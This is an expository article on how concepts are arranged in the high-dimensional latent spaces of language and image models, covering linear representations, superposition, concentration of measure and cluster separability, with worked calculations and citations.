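# The geometry of concepts in the high-dimensional latent spaces of generative models

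## What a latent space is and what it means for a concept to have a place in it

A generative model is a neural network trained on many examples to produce new text, images or other data. Because the network operates only on numbers, it converts each word or picture into a list of numbers, transforms that list in many steps, and converts the result back into words or pixels. Such a list is called a vector, its entries are called coordinates, and all the lists of a given length form a vector space. A model's latent space is the vector space in which it represents its inputs or from which it generates its outputs, and each point in that space is called a latent.

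Researchers have found that the positions of latents carry information about the input, although nobody assigns meanings to these points by hand. A latent's position can indicate, for example, whether a sentence is in French, whether a review is favourable, or which day of the week a text mentions. A property of this sort is a concept (most papers call it a "feature"). The geometry of concepts is the study of where such properties lie in a latent space and how they lie relative to one another. The spaces have thousands of coordinates, so nobody can see directly where a concept lies, and the phrase "where a concept lies" has several meanings that people often confuse.

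### Vectors, lengths and angles

Two coordinates are enough to show the basic operations. Suppose a model represents the presence of a cat in a text with the vector a_cat = (1, 0) and a happy mood with a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and both of these vectors have norm 1. Their inner product is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. Here it is 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

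The model represents a text with two units of "cat" and one of "happy" as 2 × a_cat + a_happy = (2.6, 0.8). The inner product of this vector with a_cat is 2.6, which overstates the cat value because happiness also pushes the vector a little in the cat direction. The vector b_cat = (1, −0.75) recovers the correct value of 2, because it is orthogonal to a_happy and its inner product with a_cat is 1. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a similar cat-and-happy pair to distinguish a concept direction from a probe vector. The concept direction (a_cat) is the vector along which latents move when the concept is present, and the probe vector (b_cat) is the one whose inner product with a latent recovers the concept's value. They prove that the two can be almost perpendicular, so a probe vector that accurately recovers a concept's value may be a poor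 guide to the concept's direction.

### Three kinds of latent space

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table. A stack of layers then updates each vector, mixing in information from the other tokens. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term "latent space" to each layer separately. This usage is sensible because a direction that represents a concept at layer 10 may not represent it at layer 40.

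The width of these spaces is an engineering choice. The developers of *GLM-4.5* (2025) made their model narrower and deeper than its competitors because they found that deeper models reasoned better; its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), is wider again and has fewer layers. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers of 7,168 coordinates and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so its embedding table alone holds about eighteen vectors for every dimension. (Between layers this model carries four such vectors side by side, 28,672 numbers in all, though each layer still takes only 7,168 as its input.)

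The training objective rewards good predictions of the next token but doesn't specify where concepts such as French or happiness should go in this space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could multiply every word embedding by some invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, and obtain a model with identical outputs but different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate of an embedding to mean anything. The matrix can also stretch the space, changing lengths and angles, so the cosine between two embeddings depends partly on how the model happens to store them.

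A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent or code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that array. In *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the latent's height and width are those of the image divided by a factor f, and each position holds C numbers, called channels. According to *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the current model uses f = 16 and C = 64, while its predecessor used f = 8 and C = 16. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, both latents have 262,144 coordinates, a twelfth of the number of colour values in the image. The current model's latent has a quarter as many positions, with four times as many numbers at each.

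Designers constrain this space more than they constrain a language model's. Training rewards faithful reconstruction but also pulls the codes towards a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. The encoder's architecture also ties coordinates to places in the picture. In the VAE of the image generator Flux, each position in the code matches a patch of eight by eight pixels (*Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, 2025). Moving a cat across the picture therefore changes which coordinates represent it.

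The last kind of space is the space of noise vectors from which an image generator starts. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to training images, while a flow-matching model learns a differential equation that turns noise into images. Both start from a vector whose coordinates are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) stress in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models* that both can run deterministically, so that the starting vector fully determines the image, and that running them backwards ("inversion") recovers the starting vector of an existing picture. In a text-to-image model the prompt also guides every step, so much of the picture's content comes from the prompt's vector and the rest from the noise.

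Here the designers choose the distribution before training, and training does not change it. The density of latents therefore has a known formula. It is highest at the origin and falls off smoothly in all directions, with no clumps, although samples almost never land near the origin, as the theorems on high dimensions explain. A concept in such a space can only correspond to a region rather than a dense spot. For example, the concept of a car corresponds to the set of noise vectors that the model turns into pictures of cars. Training shapes the map from that region to pictures.

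The noise and the VAE code often share one set of coordinates, which causes a lot of confusion. Generators such as Stable Diffusion run the whole diffusion process on compressed codes, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, and pass the final code to the decoder. The noise then has the same shape as a code, and the literature calls both "latents", though the noise comes from a fixed Gaussian and the code from a trained encoder.

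| Latent | Example | Coordinates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at one layer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Activation at one layer | GLM-5 | 6,144 | *GLM-5* |
| Activation at one layer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| VAE code, 1,024 × 1,024 image | Qwen-Image-2.0 | 262,144 | computed from *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |
| Gaussian noise | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 36,864 | computed from Bodin and colleagues |
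| Gaussian noise | Stable Diffusion 3 | 147,456 | computed from Bodin and colleagues |

The two noise figures come from the logarithm of the density at the origin, which Bodin and colleagues give as −33,875 and −135,503. Each coordinate contributes −½ ln 2π, about −0.919, to the logarithm, so dividing each value by that amount gives the number of coordinates.

### A cloud, a direction or a curved surface

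The place of a concept can mean a cloud, a group of latents that share a meaning and lie closer to one another than to the rest. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) described the activations of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, entirely as such clouds. They fitted up to 32,000 Gaussian clouds to 100 million activations, each cloud with a centre and ten directions in which its members vary. Some clouds were narrow and held a single word, such as "National", in different contexts. Others were broad and covered a theme such as films. Emotions took up several neighbouring clouds. The researcher sets the number of clouds in advance, so it isn't evidence about the model. The contents of the clouds are more informative, and they differed between the two models. At 32,000 clouds, most of Llama's were still broad, whereas Gemma's had shifted towards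 narrow ones.

A direction is a place in a looser sense, because it has no location. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" lands near "queen". If gender is a direction, the same step should work from any starting word, but it often does not. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite earlier results in which GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of such analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. The difference between a cloud and a direction also matters for interventions. Pushing an activation towards a cloud means moving it part of the way to a fixed centre, whereas pushing it along a direction means adding the same vector wherever the activation is.

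A curve or curved surface may better describe a concept that has many ordered values. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week and the months of the year each arranged in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A straight line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, even though they are adjacent days. Engels and colleagues call a concept irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The circle of days comes much closer to meeting this definition than latitude and longitude, which would fail because they can be two separate concepts. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) generalises the idea by treating a concept as a set of values with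 a distance between them. The set may be a single point, a tree or a continuous interval. Other examples include a curve for the number of characters in a line of text, cited in *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), and a bowl-shaped surface for colours in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026).

The days of the week also show that the same activations can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved an activation around it at constant speed. The later layers' response barely changed near each day but changed abruptly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had reported that early hours shift a day's activation towards the day before and late hours towards the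 day after. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The irrelevant phrase "very rainy" moved the activation about as far as the hours did. Activations from ordinary web text also fell into seven groups, with the arcs between them empty. For the days of the week, the continuous circle therefore seems to be a curve that researchers drew through seven separate clusters. The experiment does not show whether the same is true of years or colours, which do vary continuously.

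### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

Most work on concepts in language models assumes that the right kind of place is a direction. The linear representation hypothesis makes the assumption precise. It claims that the activation f(x) for an input x is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions:

f(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the direction of concept i, and zᵢ(x) measures how strongly the concept is present in x. The vector (2.6, 0.8) above was such a sum. Elhage and colleagues note that the values zᵢ(x) may depend on the text in a very complicated way; only the step from the values to the activation has to be linear. Garg and colleagues add that the formula does not guarantee linear accessibility, the stronger claim that a probe vector can recover each value with an inner product.

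In the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept has a single direction, and the circles of days and months count against this. In the weak version, some concepts do, which is so easy to satisfy that Lee and colleagues doubt it should be called a hypothesis. They argue that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the data. Their best example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the first pair would have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

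Engels and colleagues fix the formula by letting a concept have its own small flat subspace, such as a plane, instead of a line. A circle can then fit inside the plane. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

If concepts are directions, a model can represent m concepts in d dimensions even when m is greater than d. This is called superposition, and it means that the directions cannot all be orthogonal. If the tiny model had a third concept, "is in French", with direction (0, 1), a perfect probe for cats would have to be orthogonal to both the happy and the French directions. In a plane, only the zero vector is orthogonal to both. The old probe (1, −0.75) gives −0.75 for a French text with no cat in it. This kind of error, in which other active concepts change the reading for one concept, is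 called interference. A neuron that outputs zero for every negative input would correct this reading to 0, but a French text with one unit of "cat" would still score 0.25 instead of 1.

Elhage and colleagues argue that models can tolerate this interference when concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are active in any one text, because most pairs are then rarely active together. A high-dimensional space also helps, because almost all pairs of directions in it are nearly perpendicular, so concepts that are active together interfere only slightly.

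Three questions therefore need evidence. The first is how densely concepts are packed. For clouds, density is their spread compared with the distance between them; for directions, it is the angles between them; for curves, it is the spacing of values along them. The second is what determines where concepts are placed. The candidates are the training data, the objective, the architecture and the geometry of high-dimensional space itself, which produces regularities even without learning. The third is how to check that a proposed structure is real, since a curve can be drawn through any seven points and a fitting procedure will return as many clouds as the researcher requests.

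## Theorems on length, distance and density in high dimensions

Some regularities in a latent space come from its high dimension alone and would appear even if the model had learned nothing. Mathematicians identify them by studying random vectors, whose coordinates carry no meaning. The usual choice is the standard Gaussian vector X = (X₁, …, X_d), whose d coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Image generators start from this kind of noise. A few lines of algebra give the lengths of such vectors and the angles and distances between them, and most of these results contradict what one would expect from points drawn on paper.

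### Length

The squared norm of X is X₁² + … + X_d². Each term has an average of 1, because the average square of a variable with mean 0 is its variance. The squared norm therefore has an average of d.

The variance of X₁² is the average of X₁⁴ minus the square of the average of X₁². For a standard bell curve, the average of X₁⁴ is 3 and the average of X₁² is 1, so this variance is 3 − 1 = 2. The squared norm is a sum of d such independent terms, and their variances add, so it has a variance of 2d and a standard deviation of √(2d). At d = 4,096, the squared norm has an average of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90.

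A small change δ in a number near d changes its square root by about δ/(2√d), so a standard deviation of √(2d) in the squared norm becomes about √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.71, in the norm. The norm is about √d, but d cancels out of its standard deviation, which is about 0.7 whether the vector has a hundred coordinates or a million. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer value for the average norm, √(d − ½). Subtracting the square of this average from the average squared norm gives a variance of d − (d − ½) = ½, which confirms the standard deviation of about 0.71.

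Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that the average norm of a random vector with d independent standard Gaussian coordinates lies within 1/√d of √d, and that the variance of the norm is at most 2. In his simulations, a hundred such vectors with a million coordinates each had an average norm of 1,000.03 and a variance of 0.44, close to the limiting value of 1/2 for large d. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, extends this kind of result to any independent coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The probability that the norm differs from √d by more than t then falls at least as fast as exp(−ct²), where c does not depend on d.

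Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell of constant thickness around a sphere whose radius grows with d. At d = 4,096, about 95% of them have a norm between 62.6 and 65.4. The samples form something much closer to a soap bubble than to the scatter plot of a two-dimensional Gaussian, where the dots are thickest in the middle.

### Angles, distances and volume

Let u and v be two random vectors of length 1. Rotating the space leaves the angle between them unchanged, so we can assume v is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine of the angle is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. It is positive as often as negative, so its average is 0. The squares of the d coordinates of u add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore exactly 1/√d.

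The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In three dimensions this is 0.58, and the cosine is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. At d = 4,096 it is 0.0156, which corresponds to less than one degree from perpendicular, so nearly every pair of random directions meets at an angle between 87 and 93 degrees. By a bound that Vershynin proves, the probability of a cosine of 0.1 or more at this dimension is below three in a billion. A reported cosine should therefore be read relative to the dimension of the space, since a value of 0.1 is ordinary between random directions in 32 dimensions but extremely unlikely in 4,096.

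The distance between two independent Gaussian samples X and Y combines both results. By the cosine rule,

‖X − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 X·Y,

where X·Y is the inner product. The averages on the right are d, d and 0, so the average squared distance is 2d. Each coordinate of X − Y has variance 2, which makes X − Y a standard Gaussian stretched by √2. The distance is therefore about √(2d), with a spread of √2 × 0.71 = 1. When Wegner drew 100 points in 10,000 dimensions, their average distance was 141.50, against a predicted 141.42.

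Random points in a high-dimensional space can all be nearly the same distance apart, unlike dots scattered on paper, which have close and distant neighbours. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a typical sample from a standard Gaussian is about 90.5 from all the others, give or take 1. Beyer and his co-authors proved a general form of this result, which is restated in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026). It concerns a fixed number of independent random points as the dimension grows. If the spread of their norms shrinks relative to the average norm, then the gap between the largest and smallest distances shrinks to nothing relative to the smallest. Mathematicians call this distance concentration. Real data often fail the condition on the norms.

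In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume also lies near its surface. Shrinking a solid body by a factor 1 − ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)^d, because each of the d dimensions contributes one factor. The outermost fraction ε of a ball's radius therefore holds 1 − (1 − ε)^d of its volume. The outer 1% of the radius holds 3% of the volume in three dimensions and practically all of it in 4,096. Vershynin sets as an exercise the result that more than 99% of the volume lies within the outermost 5/d of the radius, which is about 0.12% at d = 4,096.

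| | d = 3 | d = 32 | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average norm of a standard Gaussian | 1.60 | 5.61 | 27.70 | 64.00 |
| Spread of the norm | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Spread as a share of the norm | 42% | 13% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Spread of the cosine of two random directions | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Average distance between two samples | 2.26 | 7.94 | 39.18 | 90.50 |
| Share of a ball's volume in the outer 1% of its radius | 3% | 27% | 99.96% | all but about 10⁻¹⁸ |

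The columns correspond to a room, one position in the code of some image VAEs, an activation of the smallest GPT-2, and an activation of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At d = 32 the shell is still fairly thick and a cosine of 0.3 is not unusual, so the soap-bubble picture fits whole activations far better than it fits single positions in an image code.

Drawings mislead even people who know these results. Two random points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 2 are usually about √(2d/3) apart, or 52 at d = 4,096, because the squared difference in each coordinate averages 2/3. Wegner suggests from a sketch of the cube that the points will usually lie close to the middles of two different faces and hence about √2 apart. A random point does lie very close to some face, but far from the middle of that face.

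### Concentration of measure

Length, cosine and distance each stay close to a single value because of concentration of measure. This is the principle that a Lipschitz function of many independent variables is almost constant if it doesn't depend too much on any one of them. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance. The norm has L = 1, since moving a point by one unit changes its distance from the origin by at most one unit. Paul Lévy found the geometric fact behind the principle, and Vitali Milman turned it into a general method in the early 1970s in his work on Banach spaces, which are vector spaces with a general notion of length.

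Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, proves the version for the sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. If f is Lipschitz with constant L, the share of the sphere on which f differs from its average by t or more is at most

C exp(−c d (t/L)²),

where C and c are fixed numbers that depend on neither f nor d. The dimension sits in the exponent, so large deviations become rare very quickly.

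The proof uses Lévy's isoperimetric inequality. Thickening a region of the sphere by t means adding every point within distance t of it. Among all regions with the same area, a round cap gains the least area when thickened. Take L = 1 and let M be the median of f, so that f is at most M on at least half of the sphere. Thickening that half by t covers at least as much as thickening a hemisphere, which covers almost the whole sphere once t is a few multiples of 1/√d, because nearly all of the sphere lies within that distance of its equator. (This follows from near-orthogonality, since a point's height above the equator is its cosine with the pole.) Since f cannot rise by more than t over a distance of t, it is at most M + t on the thickened region. The same argument from the other side shows that f is at least M − t on almost all of the sphere. The median and the average differ by only about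 1/√d, so the result holds for both.

"Almost constant" is relative to the size of the vectors, however, so probes can still detect concepts. Vershynin shows that the inner product of a standard Gaussian vector with any fixed vector of length 1, such as a probe vector, follows a standard normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 whatever the dimension. That is small compared with a norm of 64, but a concept that shifts the inner product by 6 will still stand out clearly. Klartag notes that linear functions have the largest variance among smooth functions on the sphere with the same average squared slope. High dimension therefore flattens every other smooth measurement at least as much as it flattens a probe's reading.

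### Density and mass

The density of a distribution at a point is the probability per unit of volume there. The mass of a region is the probability of landing in it, which is the density added up over the region's volume. In two dimensions, regions of similar width have similar areas, so the denser region usually has more mass. In high dimensions, regions of similar width can have vastly different volumes, so the region with the highest density can contain almost none of the mass.

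The density of the standard Gaussian at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so the origin is the mode, the point of highest density. At d = 4,096 the density at the mode is about 10⁸⁸⁹ times the density at radius 64. Yet samples land near radius 64 and essentially never near the mode, because out to that radius volume grows faster than density falls. Going from radius 32 to radius 64 lowers the density by a factor of 10⁶⁶⁷ but multiplies the volume of the ball by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³. The probability that a sample falls within radius 32 is below 10⁻⁵⁶⁵.

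The same calculation explains the shell. A thin layer at radius r has volume proportional to r^(d−1) and density proportional to exp(−r²/2), so its mass is proportional to r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2). This product rises until r = √(d−1) and then falls, so samples collect near that radius, where the growth in volume balances the decline in density.

A biased coin shows the same effect. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 4,096 tosses is all heads. That sequence will almost certainly never occur, because vastly more sequences have about 2,458 heads. The zero vector in a Gaussian latent space is like the all-heads sequence. A small neighbourhood around it is more probable than any other of the same size, but samples almost never land there. The rest of the shell's interior is empty for the same reason, and the midpoint of two noise vectors, at a radius of about 45,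 lies in this region.

The phrase "a dense cluster" can therefore mislead, because in high dimensions a cluster's density depends almost entirely on its width and hardly at all on how many latents it contains. Suppose two concept clusters have the same number of latents, but one is 10% wider in every direction. In the plane, the wider cluster covers 1.21 times the area, so its density is slightly lower. In 4,096 dimensions, it fills 1.1⁴⁰⁹⁶ times the volume, which is more than 10¹⁶⁹. Even with a billion times as many latents, its density would still be lower by a factor of about 10¹⁶⁰. Density is also very sensitive to measurement error, since a 1% error in the width changes it by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

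Anyone who claims that a concept is tightly packed should therefore report distances, such as the typical distance of its members from their centre. That distance alone is not enough to determine whether two clusters overlap, as the next calculations show.

### Two pairs of clusters in 4,096 dimensions

In two Gaussian clusters with variance 1 in every coordinate and centres 6 apart, members lie about 64 from their own centre. The clusters would seem to coincide if judged by the ratio of 6 to 64.

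The two clusters also seem hard to tell apart by the distances between their members. Two members of the same cluster are about √8,192 = 90.5 apart. For members of different clusters, the gap between the centres adds 6² = 36 to the average squared distance, so they are about √8,228 = 90.7 apart. Both distances have a spread of 1, five times the difference between 90.5 and 90.7. A latent is closer to a random member of its own cluster than to a random member of the other only about 56% of the time.

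If we project every latent onto the line through the two centres, each cluster becomes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the peaks are 6 apart. A cut halfway between the peaks is three standard deviations from each, so it misclassifies only 0.13% of each cluster. The distance between two latents adds up random differences from all 4,096 directions, but only one direction carries information about the clusters, and the projection keeps only that one. Clusters in high dimensions can therefore be separate even when distances between them are not visibly larger than distances within them, unlike distinguishable groups of dots in the plane. The overlap depends on the ratio of the gap between the centres to the spread along the line joining them, which here is 6 to 1.

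However, a researcher has to find this line. Projecting onto a random direction shrinks the gap to about 6/√4,096, or 0.09, which is too small to detect by eye against a spread of 1. A researcher can instead estimate the line from labelled examples, by averaging the latents in each cluster to locate its centre. With 100 latents per cluster, the estimated line is noisy, and classifying new latents by their position along it gives an error of about 5%. With 1,000 per cluster, the error falls to about 0.3%.

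A trained model's latent space can contain clusters that a plot doesn't show. In a small experiment in *Improving the Generation of VAEs with High Dimensional Latent Spaces*, Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025) trained a VAE with 128 latent dimensions on images of handwritten digits. To visualise each image's code, they averaged its coordinates in three blocks and plotted the three averages as a point on an ordinary sphere. The points covered the sphere evenly, with no visible grouping by digit. But a classifier that labelled each code by its nearest neighbours was right 95% of the time.

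The choice of view is enough to explain why the clusters disappear in Ascarate and colleagues' plot. It keeps three directions out of 128, chosen without regard to the digits, and three such directions would on average capture only about 15% of the distance between any two cluster centres. Ascarate and colleagues instead attribute the disappearance to disorder near the equator of the high-dimensional sphere, where most of the volume is. When they retrained the VAE to squeeze all codes into a small part of the sphere, the digit clusters became visible in the same view, but the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier fell to 88%.

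Data can be extremely clustered and still look Gaussian along most directions. Klartag considers a regular simplex, the high-dimensional relative of the triangle and the tetrahedron, in which all corners are equally far apart. In 4,096 dimensions it has 4,097 corners, and if they lie at radius 64, they are 90.5 apart, the same distance as between Gaussian samples. Latents that all lie at these corners are as clustered as data can be, but their projections along most directions form an almost perfect bell curve. A single bell-shaped histogram is therefore very weak evidence that a latent space contains no clusters.

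The opposite happens with two clusters that share a centre but differ in width. In two dimensions, clusters with spreads of 1 and 0.9 in every coordinate are nearly indistinguishable, with an overlap of about 92%. In 4,096 dimensions, their members lie in thin shells with radii of about 64 and 57.6. The shells have spreads of only 0.71 and 0.64, so almost no points fall in the gap of 6.4 between them. A sphere of radius 60.6 separates the two clusters with about one error in a million on each side.

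Projected onto any line, the two clusters become bell curves with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 0.9. The best possible guess from one such projection is right only 52.5% of the time, so no single linear probe can reliably tell the clusters apart, but distance from the centre separates them easily. Clusters with the same centre can occupy different regions because a cluster's points need not lie near its centre.

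Nearest neighbours fail here too, in a stranger way. Members of the narrower cluster are about 81.5 apart and members of the wider one 90.5, but a member of one is only about 86.1 from a member of the other. Latents in the wider cluster are thus closer to the narrower cluster than to one another. A nearest-neighbour classifier would assign nearly all of them to the wrong cluster. (Latents that turn up among the neighbours of very many others are known as hubs.)

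### When coordinates are neither independent nor equally spread

All of these numbers are calculated for vectors with independent coordinates that have equal variance and a mean of 0. Activations in trained models meet none of these conditions exactly. If the linear representation hypothesis is roughly right, adding one concept to a text moves thousands of an activation's coordinates together, so the coordinates cannot be independent.

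Points can also lie in a thin shell when their coordinates depend on one another. Klartag cites his recent proof with Lehec that this is true of points drawn evenly from any convex body, once the body is shifted and stretched so that the mean is 0 and the variance is the same in every direction. Equal variance alone does not guarantee a thin shell. In Klartag's counterexample, half the points lie on a sphere of radius √(d/2) and half on one of radius √(3d/2), about 45 and 78 at d = 4,096. The variance is 1 in every direction, but the points do not lie in a single shell. A latent space that mixes narrow and broad concepts around a common centre could look like this.

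Unequal variance has a larger effect. Any cloud of latents has d perpendicular axes along which its coordinates are uncorrelated. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along them. If the mean is 0, the average squared norm is the sum of the λᵢ, and the average squared inner product of two independent latents is the sum of the λᵢ², as Vershynin shows. The size of a typical cosine is then roughly √(Σλᵢ²)/Σλᵢ. Setting this equal to 1/√d_eff gives an effective dimension,

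d_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If all the variances are equal, d_eff is d, but if a few dominate, it is much smaller. Suppose ten axes out of 4,096 carry half of the total variance in equal parts, and the other 4,086 share the rest equally. Then d_eff is 40. A typical cosine between unrelated latents rises from 0.016 to 0.16, and for a Gaussian cloud the spread of the norm rises from 1.1% to 11% of its average. Someone who used 4,096 as the effective dimension would mistake an ordinary cosine of 0.16 for one ten standard deviations from zero.

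A nonzero mean has a similar effect. If all latents share an offset whose length equals their typical distance from it, two unrelated latents have a cosine of about 0.5. Subtracting the mean before computing cosines removes this problem.

Meral and colleagues measured how far three trained image VAEs depart from the Gaussian case. The code at each image position is a vector of 16 or 32 numbers. They computed the norm of these vectors for 2,048 photographs, after applying the scaling normally used to train a generator.

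| Vectors | Coordinates | Spread of the norm as a share of its average |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 16 | 18% |
| REPA-E FLUX.1 code | 16 | 23% |
| Gaussian noise | 32 | 13% |
| VA-VAE code | 32 | 16% |
| FLUX.2 code | 32 | 20% |

Meral and colleagues describe these codes as lying in thin shells, but "thin" seems generous for a spread of 16 to 23%, and the noise has a thinner shell in every case. For a Gaussian cloud with mean 0, the relative spread is about 0.71/√d_eff, so the spread of the FLUX.2 code matches that of noise in about 12 dimensions, and the spread of the VA-VAE code matches that of noise in about 20. These conversions are rough, and the norms could also vary because some parts of a picture have longer codes than others, as in Klartag's example with two spheres. The average radius was close to √d for FLUX.2 and VA-VAE but only 0.35√d for REPA-E FLUX.1.

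Distances between real data also vary more than the theorem on random points might suggest. Burfitt and colleagues computed the difference between the largest and smallest distance, divided by the smallest, for the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 colour values. The ratio was about 10, so the most distant pair is eleven times as far apart as the closest. They call this relatively small because the longest possible distance in the space is 55.4, but that compares a ratio with a length. A better comparison is the ratio for 50,000 images of independent random pixels, which would be roughly 0.14. Part of the difference may come from a few nearly identical photographs, since the ratio divides by the distance between the closest pair. Even so, a ratio about seventy times larger is hard to reconcile with the idea that distances between real images carry no information. These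 images are represented by pixels rather than latents, but in latent spaces too, the number of coordinates alone does not determine how similar the distances are.

The intrinsic dimension of data is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. The effective dimension can be larger because it depends only on variances along straight axes. Points on a circle have an effective dimension of 2 because the circle spans a plane, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number is enough to locate a point on the circle. A long curve that winds through the whole space could have an effective dimension in the thousands and still have an intrinsic dimension of 1. The effective dimension governs typical cosines and distances across a whole cloud, but volume and density within the cloud depend on the intrinsic dimension, which researchers have to estimate from the data.

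Both examples with clusters change in 40 dimensions instead of 4,096. With centres 6 apart, distances are about 8.9 within a cluster and 10.8 between clusters, so a latent is closer to a random member of its own cluster about 90% of the time instead of 56%, and nearest neighbours become useful again. The clusters with a common centre are no longer separated, because their shells have radii of 6.3 and 5.7, and the gap between them is smaller than the thickness of either shell. A cluster that is 10% wider fills about 45 times the volume, instead of more than 10¹⁶⁹ times.

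These numbers also depend on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary for a language model's embeddings. Vershynin describes stretching the axes until all variances are equal as a standard step. If every axis has some variance, this raises the effective dimension to the full d, and random-looking pairs of latents become nearly perpendicular again. The model still computes exactly what it did before, provided its weights are adjusted to match. The stretch changes neither the intrinsic dimension nor the best possible linear separation of two clusters.

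## Theorems on how many concepts a space can hold

A space of d dimensions contains at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Suppose a weighted sum of nonzero, mutually orthogonal vectors equals zero. Taking the inner product of the sum with any one of the vectors removes every other term, so that vector's weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent vectors. A model that gave each concept its own orthogonal direction could represent at most 4,096 concepts in an activation with 4,096 coordinates, far fewer than the people, places, topics and grammatical properties that occur in text.

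A space can hold far more directions if they only have to be nearly orthogonal. How many more depends on their use, because recovering concepts from a sum of a hundred of these directions requires many more dimensions than just fitting the directions into the space.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

Garg and colleagues build a large set of directions in d dimensions by setting each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d with a coin toss. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sums of independent random terms, the cosine between two of these directions exceeds μ in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). A set of m directions has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). This bound is at most 1 when m is at most exp(dμ²/4), so some outcome of the coin tosses then keeps every cosine between −μ and μ. The space can therefore hold at least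 exp(dμ²/4) such directions.

| Largest cosine allowed | Directions guaranteed at d = 768 | Directions guaranteed at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,200 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.3 | 32 million | 10⁴⁰ |

Doubling the width squares these numbers, which is why people call the capacity exponential. But the formula gives small numbers until the width is large. With 768 dimensions and a maximum cosine of 0.1 between directions, it guarantees only 7 directions, although 768 orthogonal ones fit.

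A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions form about 500 billion pairs. The typical cosine between two directions is 0.016, and about 70 pairs have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value. The largest absolute cosine is usually about 0.11 and exceeds 0.12 less than 1% of the time, so even the closest pair is usually about 84 degrees apart.

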